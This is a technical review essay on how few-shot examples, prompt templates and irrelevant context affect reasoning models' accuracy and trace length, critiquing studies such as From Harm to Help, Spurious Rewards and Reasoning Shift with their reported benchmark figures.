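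Liu and colleagues' results call for caution because they used greedy decoding and stopped each reply at 3,000 tokens, and because the models may have memorised some of the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores alone can't rule out the possibility that a bare question helps a model recall a memorised solution and that examples interfere with this recall.

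Liu and colleagues gave several base models questions without a template and counted how often they answered instead of just continuing the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, answered least often of all the models tested. It answered more often with R1-Zero's template. The template was therefore part of what got the model to answer questions, and R1-Zero's training built on that.

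Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning with R1-Zero's template, with Qwen's chat template, and with no template. The template determined each run's starting score, but with a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40%. They interpret this to mean that a poorly matched template destroys ability the model already has, and that reinforcement learning rebuilds it.

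The results with different training questions fit this reading. With R1-Zero's template, which suited the model poorly, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, the best final score came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the tests. These problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, so they probably strengthened methods it already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also finds that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of two Qwen2.5 base models, and concludes that studies using it probably underestimate the models' accuracy at the start of training.

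So one effect of reinforcement learning is to adapt a model to its training prompt. The hypothesis also requires that the model get worse on other prompts, or at least improve less on them. We can't tell this from its scores on the training template alone.

### Placeholder text that beat the official prompt

Unfamiliar text in a prompt doesn't always lower a model's score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the study of random rewards whose baseline Chandak and colleagues criticised, also reports how Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on MATH-500 with different prompts before training. The model scored 49.4% with the official prompt, 55.8% with a generic system prompt and "Math Problem:" before the question, and 63.2% and 61.6% with prompts from two other research projects. It scored highest, 68.8%, with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page,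 before the question.

Better formatting doesn't explain why the mock Latin prompt outscored others. The scoring program could read an answer in 84.1% of replies to it, compared with 93.1% for one of the prompts that scored lower. Mock Latin must be a rare introduction to a mathematics problem, so the simplest form of the unfamiliarity hypothesis, in which any strange text lowers the score, is wrong for this model. Shao and colleagues add that other randomly chosen text doesn't always help. The 19-point spread is a reason to distrust any single comparison between two prompts, including Liu and colleagues' comparison between four examples and none.

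The same study has better evidence for the other part of the hypothesis, that the prompt pulls the model towards a particular style. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its replies to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the replies with code and 28.0% of those without. When Shao and colleagues forced each reply to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model in the same family, is bad at reasoning in code, and the same opening lowered its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%.

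A few words can therefore switch a model between methods it can already use and greatly change its accuracy, without changing its weights. When Shao and colleagues retold a few of the problems as stories, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code, even though it began by correctly restating the underlying question. Worked examples could plausibly switch R1 from long reasoning to short solutions in a similar way. But the switches in Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened before the reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on it.

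Reinforcement learning can also strengthen such a habit. During training with random rewards, the share of replies with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even though random rewards favour no method. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to the clip in the GRPO objective. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so the clip takes effect once a token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. The clip therefore restrains increases in rare tokens but not in very common ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

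If this is right, training can entrench a model's usual response to its usual prompt even when the rewards carry no information. However, *Checking the Checkers* lists the clip, memorised test questions and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and leaves the question open. The effect would in any case be much weaker in R1, because DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so a token with a probability of 0.02 could rise to 0.22 before the clip took effect.

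Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each of their prompts. The runs with the official prompt, one of the borrowed prompts and "Math Problem:" ended at similar scores, although they started at different ones. But each run used the same prompt for training and testing. Testing each trained model on the other prompts would have shown how closely training ties a model to its own prompt.

### Is reinforcement learning itself the cause?

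R1 is a poor test of this question because its training mixed several methods. DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, followed by a second round of fine-tuning that included tasks such as writing, and finally more reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could have made R1 worse at using examples in a prompt.

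DeepSeek did report 3-shot scores on DROP, the benchmark of questions about long passages, after each stage:

| Stage of R1's training | DROP, 3-shot F1 |
|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 89.8 |
| First reinforcement learning | 91.1 |
| Second fine-tuning | 88.7 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.2 |

R1's few-shot score on DROP rose after both stages of reinforcement learning and fell after the second fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning didn't lower the score in absolute terms. R1's zero-shot score on DROP, which was not reported, may have risen even more.

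Evidence from other models also suggests that reinforcement learning isn't a necessary cause. Some of R1's distilled models, which learned by imitation, also lose accuracy when the prompt contains worked examples. In Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, extra context has a related effect on checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that examples hurt the performance of the Qwen2.5-Math models even before reinforcement learning.

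Supervised fine-tuning may disturb a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used each method to train the same partly trained model on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. These scores reflect general ability and don't measure the effect of examples in the prompt. But if training on mathematics questions made a model brittle on everything else, reinforcement learning should have lowered these scores too.

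The claim that reinforcement learning causes the drop appears to be untested. A direct test would give one model the same questions with and without examples, before and after reinforcement learning, but a search found no such experiment. The closest is a side check in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), which proposes a new way to begin the replies that a model samples in training. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, then tested them with three examples on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with five on MMLU-Pro. With the new method, scores rose or stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's, and ordinary GRPO did about as well.

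Training on mathematics questions therefore didn't damage these models' few-shot performance on other subjects. But the team didn't run either benchmark without examples, so it's unknown whether the benefit of examples shrank. The models were also ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and their short mathematics training was much less extensive than R1's training.

Both kinds of prompt are necessary because examples can start to "hurt" without the few-shot score ever falling. Let $Z$ be the zero-shot score and $F$ the few-shot score. The effect of training on the value of examples is

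$$D = (F_{\text{after}} - Z_{\text{after}}) - (F_{\text{before}} - Z_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose training raises the zero-shot score from 50% to 80% and the few-shot score from 55% to 75%. The model does much better with both prompts, but examples used to raise its score by 5 points and now lower it by 5, so $D$ is −10. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would report that few-shot prompting degrades its performance, while one who tracked only the few-shot score would report a gain of 20 points. R1's rising DROP scores and DeepSeek's warning about examples could therefore both be accurate.

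Even a clearly negative $D$ wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because in most of this research the models trained with reinforcement learning are also the ones trained mostly on single questions. GRPO doesn't require single questions. A developer could put solved examples before some of the training questions, and the objective would then reward good answers after examples too.

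Testing whether reinforcement learning or the format of the training prompts makes examples harmful would take four versions of one model. Two would be trained by reinforcement learning and two by imitation, and in each pair one would practise on single questions and the other on prompts with examples. If only the two single-question versions did worse with examples, the training prompts would be responsible. The existing evidence suggests that they are, since Yin and Wang's models, which had examples in their training documents, improved greatly with one example, while the Qwen2.5-Math models, which probably learned from single questions and answers, lost accuracy with four. But these models also differ in size, task, training data and almost everything else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

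## How worked examples mislead a reasoning model

Examples may also hurt because of what they contain. A model could copy steps that don't apply to the new question, or miss the one idea that does. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that both happen even with examples that should be close to ideal. Their evidence that accuracy falls is fairly good, but their explanation rests mainly on a few case studies, and in the most prominent one, the step they call a mistake is correct.

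### Examples written by R1

The worked examples in most benchmarks were written for older, weaker models, so a reasoning model might do worse simply because it imitates reasoning inferior to its own. To test this, Wang and colleagues took their examples from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of 114,000 math, science, programming and puzzle problems with reasoning traces written by R1. For each test question, a program searched the collection for the most similar questions and put them in the prompt, along with R1's traces and answers.

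The test questions were the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The five models were two Qwen models distilled from R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models. The paper gives the Qwen3 sizes as 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Qwen3 has no 1.5B or 3B model. The paper's later results are for Qwen3-1.7B, so the first two were probably the 1.7B and 4B models.

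Every model did worse with examples on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | roughly 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

Wang and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original score. A 35-point drop from 50% leaves 15%, while a 35% relative drop leaves 32.5%. Points seem more likely, because the abstract describes GPT-4.1's rise from 34.0 to 48.0 in a later experiment as "+14.0%". If so, the largest drop must belong to one of the bigger models, because Qwen3-1.7B scored only 36.0% without examples and losing 35 points would have left it near 1%.

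This study doesn't have the weak baseline that undermined Ge and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, within DeepSeek's recommended range, and averaged five runs. Their zero-shot GPQA scores for the 7B and 14B distilled models, 51.3% and 59.5%, are close to DeepSeek's own 49.1% and 59.1%.

Prompt length is a separate problem for the three-example results. The AIME examples had traces averaging 6,142 tokens and answers averaging 751, so three would take over 20,000 tokens. The team set a maximum context length of up to 32,000 tokens. If that limit covers both the prompt and the reply, as it normally would, about 12,000 tokens would be left for solving a competition problem, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768 for the reply alone. Three GPQA examples need fewer than 10,000 tokens, and the GPQA drops were much smaller. Some of the large AIME drop may therefore come from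 replies that ran out of tokens. A single AIME example leaves about 25,000 tokens, so the limit is less likely to explain the one-example drop.

The examples in this experiment hurt the distilled models even though the models had learned from R1's traces and knew the style well. Unfamiliarity could still help explain the harm, because the models had learned to write such traces after a question and had probably never seen one in a prompt before the question.

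### Harm to the reasoning and harm to the answer

Wang and colleagues separate two places where examples can do damage. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning trace, $y$ its final answer and $D$ the examples. Then

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, given the question and the examples. The second is the probability that it then gives a particular answer. The equation is a basic rule of probability that holds for any model, so it doesn't explain anything by itself, but it lets an evaluator remove $D$ from one factor and leave it in the other.

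Suppose a model writes a sound reasoning trace 60% of the time, gives the right answer after 95% of sound traces, and never gives the right answer after an unsound one. It scores 57%. If worked examples in the prompt reduce the share of sound traces to 50% and the share of those followed by the right answer to 90%, the score falls to 45%. Removing the examples after the trace but before the answer would restore the 90% to 95%, but the score would rise only to 47.5% because the examples would already have made fewer traces sound.

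Wang and colleagues tried a method they call two-step inference. The model first reads the examples and the question and writes its reasoning trace. The evaluator then cuts the output where the trace ends, deletes the examples, and has the model answer from the question and the trace alone. For both Qwen3-1.7B and the 7B distilled model, this did better than an ordinary one-example prompt but worse than the prompt without examples. A reasoning model has done most of its work by the end of the trace, which usually contains the answer by then, so removing the examples afterwards probably can't undo all the harm they caused.

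### The digits problem

Wang and colleagues describe two failures and call the first "semantic misleading". The example is worded like the question, so the model treats them as the same problem and copies steps from the example into its answer.

Wang and colleagues' main illustration is an AIME problem about counting the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but the task is to find two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its trace describes splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. After reading it, the model concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions of the eight-digit number each sum to 18. They treat this as a copied step that ignores the rules for divisibility by 22.

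But the conclusion is true. A number is divisible by 22 if its last digit is even and the difference between those two sums is a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, which is even, so the difference between the two sums must also be even, which rules out 11. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. That leaves only zero, so both sums are 18.

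A model given no examples would also need to reach 18 on the way to the right answer, so finding 18 in the trace is poor evidence of copying. The model may still have reasoned badly. It could have taken 18 from the example without deriving it, and if it left out the requirement that the last digit be even, it would have counted 4,608 numbers instead of 2,304.

The case is better evidence about how the examples were chosen. Wang and colleagues describe them as closely matched to the questions, but a search for similar questions can return a problem that shares a phrase and needs a different method. A teacher would choose an example that uses the same method as the question. The team didn't test random examples or ones matched by method, so the experiment can't show that surface similarity caused the harm, although some later experiments find that dissimilar examples work better.

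### The seating problem

In the second failure, the opposite of the first, the example contains a useful method but the model doesn't apply it. The AIME problem is to count the sets of chairs that eight people can occupy in a row of 16 so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. In the example problem, certain neighbours can't be together, and the trace lists every adjacent pair (A–B, B–C and so on).

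According to Wang and colleagues, the model should have borrowed the listing method and written out the pairs of adjacent chairs, from 1–2 and 2–3 up to 15–16. It would then have found that the rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. Instead, it skipped the list and treated the rule as forbidding any two adjacent occupied chairs. That stricter rule allows only 9 sets of chairs instead of 2,907.

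This error could equally be an instance of the first failure. The rule in the example is a ban on adjacent pairs, so the model may have copied the rule instead of the method. The two failures are hard to tell apart whenever a model takes the wrong thing from an example.

The paper's appendix has a clearer case from physics. The task is to find how far a fast-moving particle travels before it decays. The example calculates the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens it to account for time dilation (moving clocks run slow), and multiplies by the speed. The model skipped the time dilation step and got too short a distance. Nothing in the example could have suggested the wrong answer, so the model failed to use the example's help.

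Such cases show that these errors occur, but not that they cause the drop in accuracy. The 7B distilled model gets 58% of its AIME attempts wrong without any examples, so the team would have found plenty of bad traces anyway. The relevant errors are on questions the model answers correctly without the example and incorrectly with it. Wang and colleagues don't count how many of these involve copied steps. They also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that examples shorten the model's reasoning regardless of their content.

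### Measuring what models copy

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, do count copying, though in long documents rather than worked examples. Their measure is the share of short runs of tokens in the reasoning trace that also occur in the prompt:

$$\text{Overlap}_n = \frac{\text{runs of } n \text{ tokens in the trace that also occur in the prompt}}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ tokens in the trace}}$$

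A three-token run in a reasoning trace can match the prompt by accident, but a ten-token match is almost certainly copied. The team gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems whose relevant facts were scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of filler. All of them copied more from the prompt as it grew. At the longest setting, more than half of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's traces came from the prompt.

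DeepSeek-V3.2, the model the team studied most closely, got 55–64% of the problems right when its ten-token overlap was below 0.4. At higher overlaps, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The pattern remained when the team compared problems that needed the same number of steps. Correct traces also contained more text copied from the relevant facts and less from the filler.

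This makes harmful copying by reasoning models much more plausible as a general problem. But a model may reread and copy the prompt because it is already lost, so the correlation doesn't show whether the copying or the confusion came first. The numbers in few-shot examples are a kind of filler, since they belong to other problems. The same measure could therefore test Wang and colleagues' explanation, as long as it ignored phrases that also appear in the question, such as "the digits 1 to 8".

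Measuring overlap by shared three-word runs would miss some kinds of copying, however. The worked example "5 boxes of 8 pens make 40 pens" and the trace "4 trays of 12 rolls make 48 rolls" share no run of three words, so their overlap is zero, even though the trace follows the example's method exactly. The borrowed method is correct here, but the measure would also miss a wrong one.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tests more directly whether models borrow methods from examples, by varying whether the examples' procedure fits the question. Each prompt contained ten examples with the formula and arithmetic written out. When the examples solved the same task as the question, accuracy was at least 98.6% in all five sets of results. When they solved a related task with a different formula, accuracy was between 62.2% and 85.6%. Compared with giving no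 examples, the related examples lowered accuracy in three of the five sets, by up to 10.8 points, and raised it in the other two, by up to 11.6 points. Following an example's procedure works very well when the procedure fits, which may be why models also try it when it doesn't.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) present controlled evidence in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that correct examples can also mislead. They rewrote some of the examples in a prompt but kept their number, order and format the same and every answer correct. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they changed sentences such as "I can say ... that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say ..." and updated the label. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score. The team's explanation is that so many negations lead the model to predict a reversal where there isn't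 one. In word problems, adding irrelevant numbers to the examples, such as the weight of some marbles when the question is how many there are, could also lower accuracy. Since only the content of the examples changed, it must be responsible for these drops, but the team didn't measure whether the models copied steps from the examples.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to measuring the other failure, not using a good method. It tested whether 15 open models could continue from another model's partial reasoning. Even with correct guiding steps, the models solved fewer than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were beyond their own ability. These steps came from a solution to the same problem. Extracting a method from a solution to a different problem should be harder still.

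Wang and colleagues also cite *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that zero-shot prompts beat worked examples, but that study didn't test this. It gave models the same answer-only examples in every condition and compared answering immediately with reasoning first. The tasks required the model to work out a hidden rule, such as how one grid of symbols turns into another. Across 16 models and nine datasets, answering immediately was 5.1 points better on average.

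In a follow-up experiment that tested the two stages of such a task separately, models were worse at inferring the rule from examples than at applying a rule they were given. Zheng and colleagues also tested R1 separately on three of the datasets. It averaged 26.8% with its long reasoning, hardly more than the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 got by answering immediately. So even a strong reasoning model is weak at finding the general idea in a set of examples. However, Wang and colleagues' examples include written-out reasoning, which should make the idea easier to find.

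### Insight-to-Solve

Wang and colleagues' main remedy, Insight-to-Solve or I2S, has the model look for the useful idea before it tries to solve anything. It uses one example and three steps:

1. The model sees the example question and the new question, without either solution, and describes how they are alike and how they differ.
2. It reads the example's reasoning and extracts strategies that should carry over. The prompt tells it not to solve the new question yet.
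3. It solves the new question using the comparison and the extracted strategies, without seeing the example's reasoning.

In the chair problem, the first step could point out that one question restricts pairs and the other restricts threes. The second could extract the advice to list adjacent seats, and the third would apply it. The third step no longer includes the example's reasoning, so the model can't copy that reasoning word for word. But the printed prompt for this step still includes the example question, which is the source of the misleading resemblance. So I2S removes less of the example than the paper's description suggests.

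A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of revision. In each round, the model suggests possible errors and ways to check them, chooses the most promising suggestion, and rewrites its reasoning accordingly.

Both versions beat the plain zero-shot prompt, but they also use more computation. A fairer rival is majority voting, in which the model answers the question several times without examples and the most common answer wins. These are the accuracies in percent:

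| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Vote of 3 | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Distilled 14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Distilled 7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Distilled 14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

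The team compares I2S with a vote of 3 and I2S+ with a vote of 32 because the model processes the question a similar number of times in each pair. I2S beats the vote of 3 in every comparison, but by at most 0.2 points on GPQA. Its 1.3-point lead with the 7B model on AIME equals two correct answers out of 150 attempts (five runs of 30 problems). The vote of 32 beats I2S+ in four of the six rows.

The I2S+ scores are also slightly inflated. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy after one, two and three rounds of revision, and their main results use whichever number of rounds did best on the test itself. Someone using the method on new questions wouldn't know which number to choose. On AIME, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.7% after one round, 40.7% after two and 42.0% after three, and the paper reports 42.7%.

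I2S stops examples from hurting performance, but it is less clear whether they help, because the team didn't run the same steps without an example or with an irrelevant one. The 14B model scored 56.7% on AIME with Self-Refine, an older method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without examples, compared with 54.0% with plain I2S. The largest gain in the paper was 14 points on AIME for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model and may benefit more from any prompt that makes it work in stages. The gain for o1-mini, a reasoning model, was 2.7 points.

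### Whole traces and pieces of traces

A later study repeated much of this experiment with stronger models and a more useful set of comparisons. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, also searched a large collection for reasoning traces on similar problems, this time written by a Gemini model, and put the top three results in the prompt. They tested whole traces, 512-token pieces of traces, and summaries that another model had written in advance. They also tried random passages from ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. These are the scores on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME:

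| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Random passages | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Whole traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Pieces of traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step summaries | 91.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |

Whole traces hurt one model, made no difference to another and greatly helped the third. On GPQA Diamond, they lowered all three scores by 1 to 3 points. This result is much milder than the consistent drops Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because the models were stronger or because the Gemini traces were shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain may be partly artificial, because the team capped replies at 16,000 tokens. On one problem that the paper describes in detail, all eight of the model's zero-shot replies stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer.

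The summaries support the idea behind I2S, since they keep the method, drop most of the detail, and raised all three AIME scores. But the unedited pieces did at least as well on AIME, and a model can copy from them word for word as easily as from a whole trace. If copying were the main problem, the pieces should have lowered scores too. They are much shorter than whole traces, and the search can pick out the relevant passage, so the amount of surrounding text may matter more than the chance to copy. GPT-OSS-120B also lost 5 points, or three problems, both with whole traces and with random passages, which contain no similar solution to copy.

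## How extra context shortens reasoning

GPT-OSS-120B lost as much accuracy from random passages as from whole reasoning traces, so extra text may hurt performance regardless of its content. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested this directly and found that irrelevant text makes reasoning traces much shorter, mainly because the model does less checking once it has an answer. The shortening is well established, but it's less clear how much it contributes to the drop in accuracy from few-shot prompting. Accuracy often doesn't fall when traces get shorter, and the paper did not test worked examples.

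### One problem in four settings

The team gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings:

- alone, with an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer
- beside a second, independent problem in the same message
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data"
- as the second turn of a chat that began with a different problem

The problems came from GPQA Diamond and IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers. Each model could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning, so hitting that limit can't explain much here, though a token limit may have been a problem in Wang and colleagues' three-example tests.

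The chat setting is close to a 1-shot prompt whose example is formatted as an earlier exchange. If the first turn asks about the pens and the second about the baker's rolls, the context contains a problem, a solution and then a new problem. But nobody chose the first problem to help with the second, and the earlier solution is presumably the model's own, so it could be wrong.

Rodionov and colleagues also don't specify whether the first answer's reasoning trace stayed in the prompt. If the chat template deleted it, the model saw only a finished solution. This can affect performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier traces improved reasoning models' results by about 2–5% on a multi-turn tool-use test.

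### Much shorter traces, uneven losses

These are the GPQA Diamond results, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. For the two-problem setting, the token count is per problem.

| Model | Alone | Chat | Long text | Second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 83.8% (4,722) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.6% (7,279) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | 78.5% (1,353) | 82.6% (2,047) | 79.8% (2,219) |
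| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% (10,762) | 72.5% (4,476) | 57.6% (3,711) | 64.0% (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% (12,927) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.6% (10,922) | 89.4% (7,918) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | 73.2% (4,669) | 78.0% (7,619) | 70.7% (7,635) |

In the chat setting, traces were 58–74% shorter for all five models, but the loss in accuracy varied a lot. Gemini's traces shrank the most, yet it lost only 0.9 points, which is about four answers out of 396 (198 questions, two runs each) and could easily be noise. Kimi lost 8.4 points even though its traces shrank the least. GPT-OSS-120B had the worst result, falling more than 20 points after the Shakespeare text.

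On the olympiad problems, long text still shortened every model's traces and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points, but the chat setting had less effect than on GPQA. Gemini's traces were only 6% shorter in the chat setting and Kimi's were slightly longer, although the paper states that all the models wrote much shorter traces in the altered settings. The chat affected Qwen3.5-27B most, shortening its traces by 40% and lowering its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the chat shortened the same model's traces from 22,837 tokens to 6,222 and lowered its accuracy from 87% to 81%.

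The long text hurt results mostly on problems that were already moderately or very difficult for the models. The team ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the text, using Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B.

Reasoning generally gets shorter as more text is added to the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B on MATH-500, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the trace by 18%, and much longer insertions shortened it by about half. The subject of the text hardly mattered. With lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics in place of Shakespeare, GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.5% on the olympiad problems, compared with 64.0% with Shakespeare, and its traces were slightly shorter. This is the closest the study comes to using real examples, but the lemmas were not matched to the problems.

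But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. On GPQA, one earlier exchange shortened the traces of four of the five models more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did, although the exchange was presumably far shorter.

### Less checking after the first answer

To find out what the shorter traces left out, Rodionov and colleagues located the point where each trace first stated a candidate answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached that point after 797 tokens when it saw the problem alone and after 698 when the problem followed long text. It then wrote another 2,624 tokens in the first case and 1,677 in the second. So about 90% of the reduction came after the first candidate answer, where the model would normally check its work. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, the figure was about 97%.

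A shorter trace might end early because of something in the reasoning itself, such as a cleaner solution. To rule this out, the team took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt:

| In the new 64 tokens | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ended | 21% | 26% | 46% |
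| "Wait" appeared | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "Alternatively" appeared | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "But" appeared | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence in the paper. The same test on Gemma suggests that chat turns can matter more than long text. When Gemma continued traces it had written without extra context, 35.0% of them ended when nothing was added, 35.5% when long text was added, 56.8% when one earlier exchange was added, and 60.7% when four were.

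Extra text also made the model more confident in the same work. Qwen3-32B rated partial solutions it had written without extra context. It gave the top rating to 62.0% of them when the prompt had no extra text, 90.4% when the prompt included 16,000 irrelevant tokens, and 78.4% in a chat. Higher confidence could lead the model to check its answers less, but the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the early stopping.

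Losing these checks may not reduce accuracy much. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that over 90% of the checks after a first answer left the answer unchanged. Everything written after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. This helps explain why Gemini scored almost the same on GPQA with three quarters less reasoning.

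But that also makes it hard to attribute GPT-OSS-120B's 20-point loss to missing checks alone. Checking may help more on science questions than on mathematics. Rodionov and colleagues located the missing text using MATH-500, which is easy for these models, and the shortening may work differently on hard problems. Kang and colleagues found that models reach a first answer much later on harder tests, so a shorter trace there could also mean a shorter search for the answer.

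Another experiment suggests that the damage goes beyond skipped checks. The team took traces written after long text on the olympiad problems, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the model continue, either with the long text still in the prompt or with it removed:

| Model | Original score after long text | Rechecked, text kept | Rechecked, text removed | Problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
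| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Checking worked better without the irrelevant text, so the text made the checks less effective as well as less frequent. With the text removed, Gemma recovered most of its loss but Qwen recovered less than a quarter, which suggests that many of Qwen's traces already contained errors that checking didn't fix. Wang and colleagues got a similar partial recovery when they removed worked examples before the final answer.

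### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

If this effect came from reinforcement learning on single questions, it should be absent before that stage. Rodionov and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. The reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse replies), then reinforcement learning. These are the MATH-500 results, again with average tokens in brackets:

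| Olmo 3 version | Alone | Long text | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 94.5% (2,671) | 91.4% (1,908) | 89.1% (1,611) |
| After preference training | 93.5% (3,051) | 91.0% (2,437) | 88.7% (2,395) |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.2% (3,664) | 93.2% (2,859) | 92.2% (2,788) |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 91.2% (925) | 89.8% (1,162) | 90.5% (1,089) |

The effect already appears after supervised fine-tuning, when a chat shortens traces by 40% and lowers the score by 5.4 points. After reinforcement learning, the reductions are 24% and 3.0 points. So reinforcement learning didn't create the effect in this model, and the later stages may have weakened it. The team didn't test a base model, so the effect could be older than the first checkpoint in the table.

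The ordinary Olmo model wrote longer replies with extra context, which suggests that the shortening is related to learning to reason at length. Results from Qwen3.5-27B, which can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, partly support this. On MATH-500, long text shortened its reasoning traces by 53%, but its ordinary replies by only 19%.

### Making the model think longer

Rodionov and colleagues tried several prompts asking models to think more on the olympiad problems. The best was one that DeepSeek wrote for its V4 model, which calls for "absolute maximum" effort. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's traces after long text were 14% longer, but its traces without the text were also longer, so adding the text still shortened them by 51%. Its accuracy after long text fell from 64.0% to 61.8%, while accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma. Qwen's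 traces got slightly shorter, so its gain didn't come from thinking for longer.

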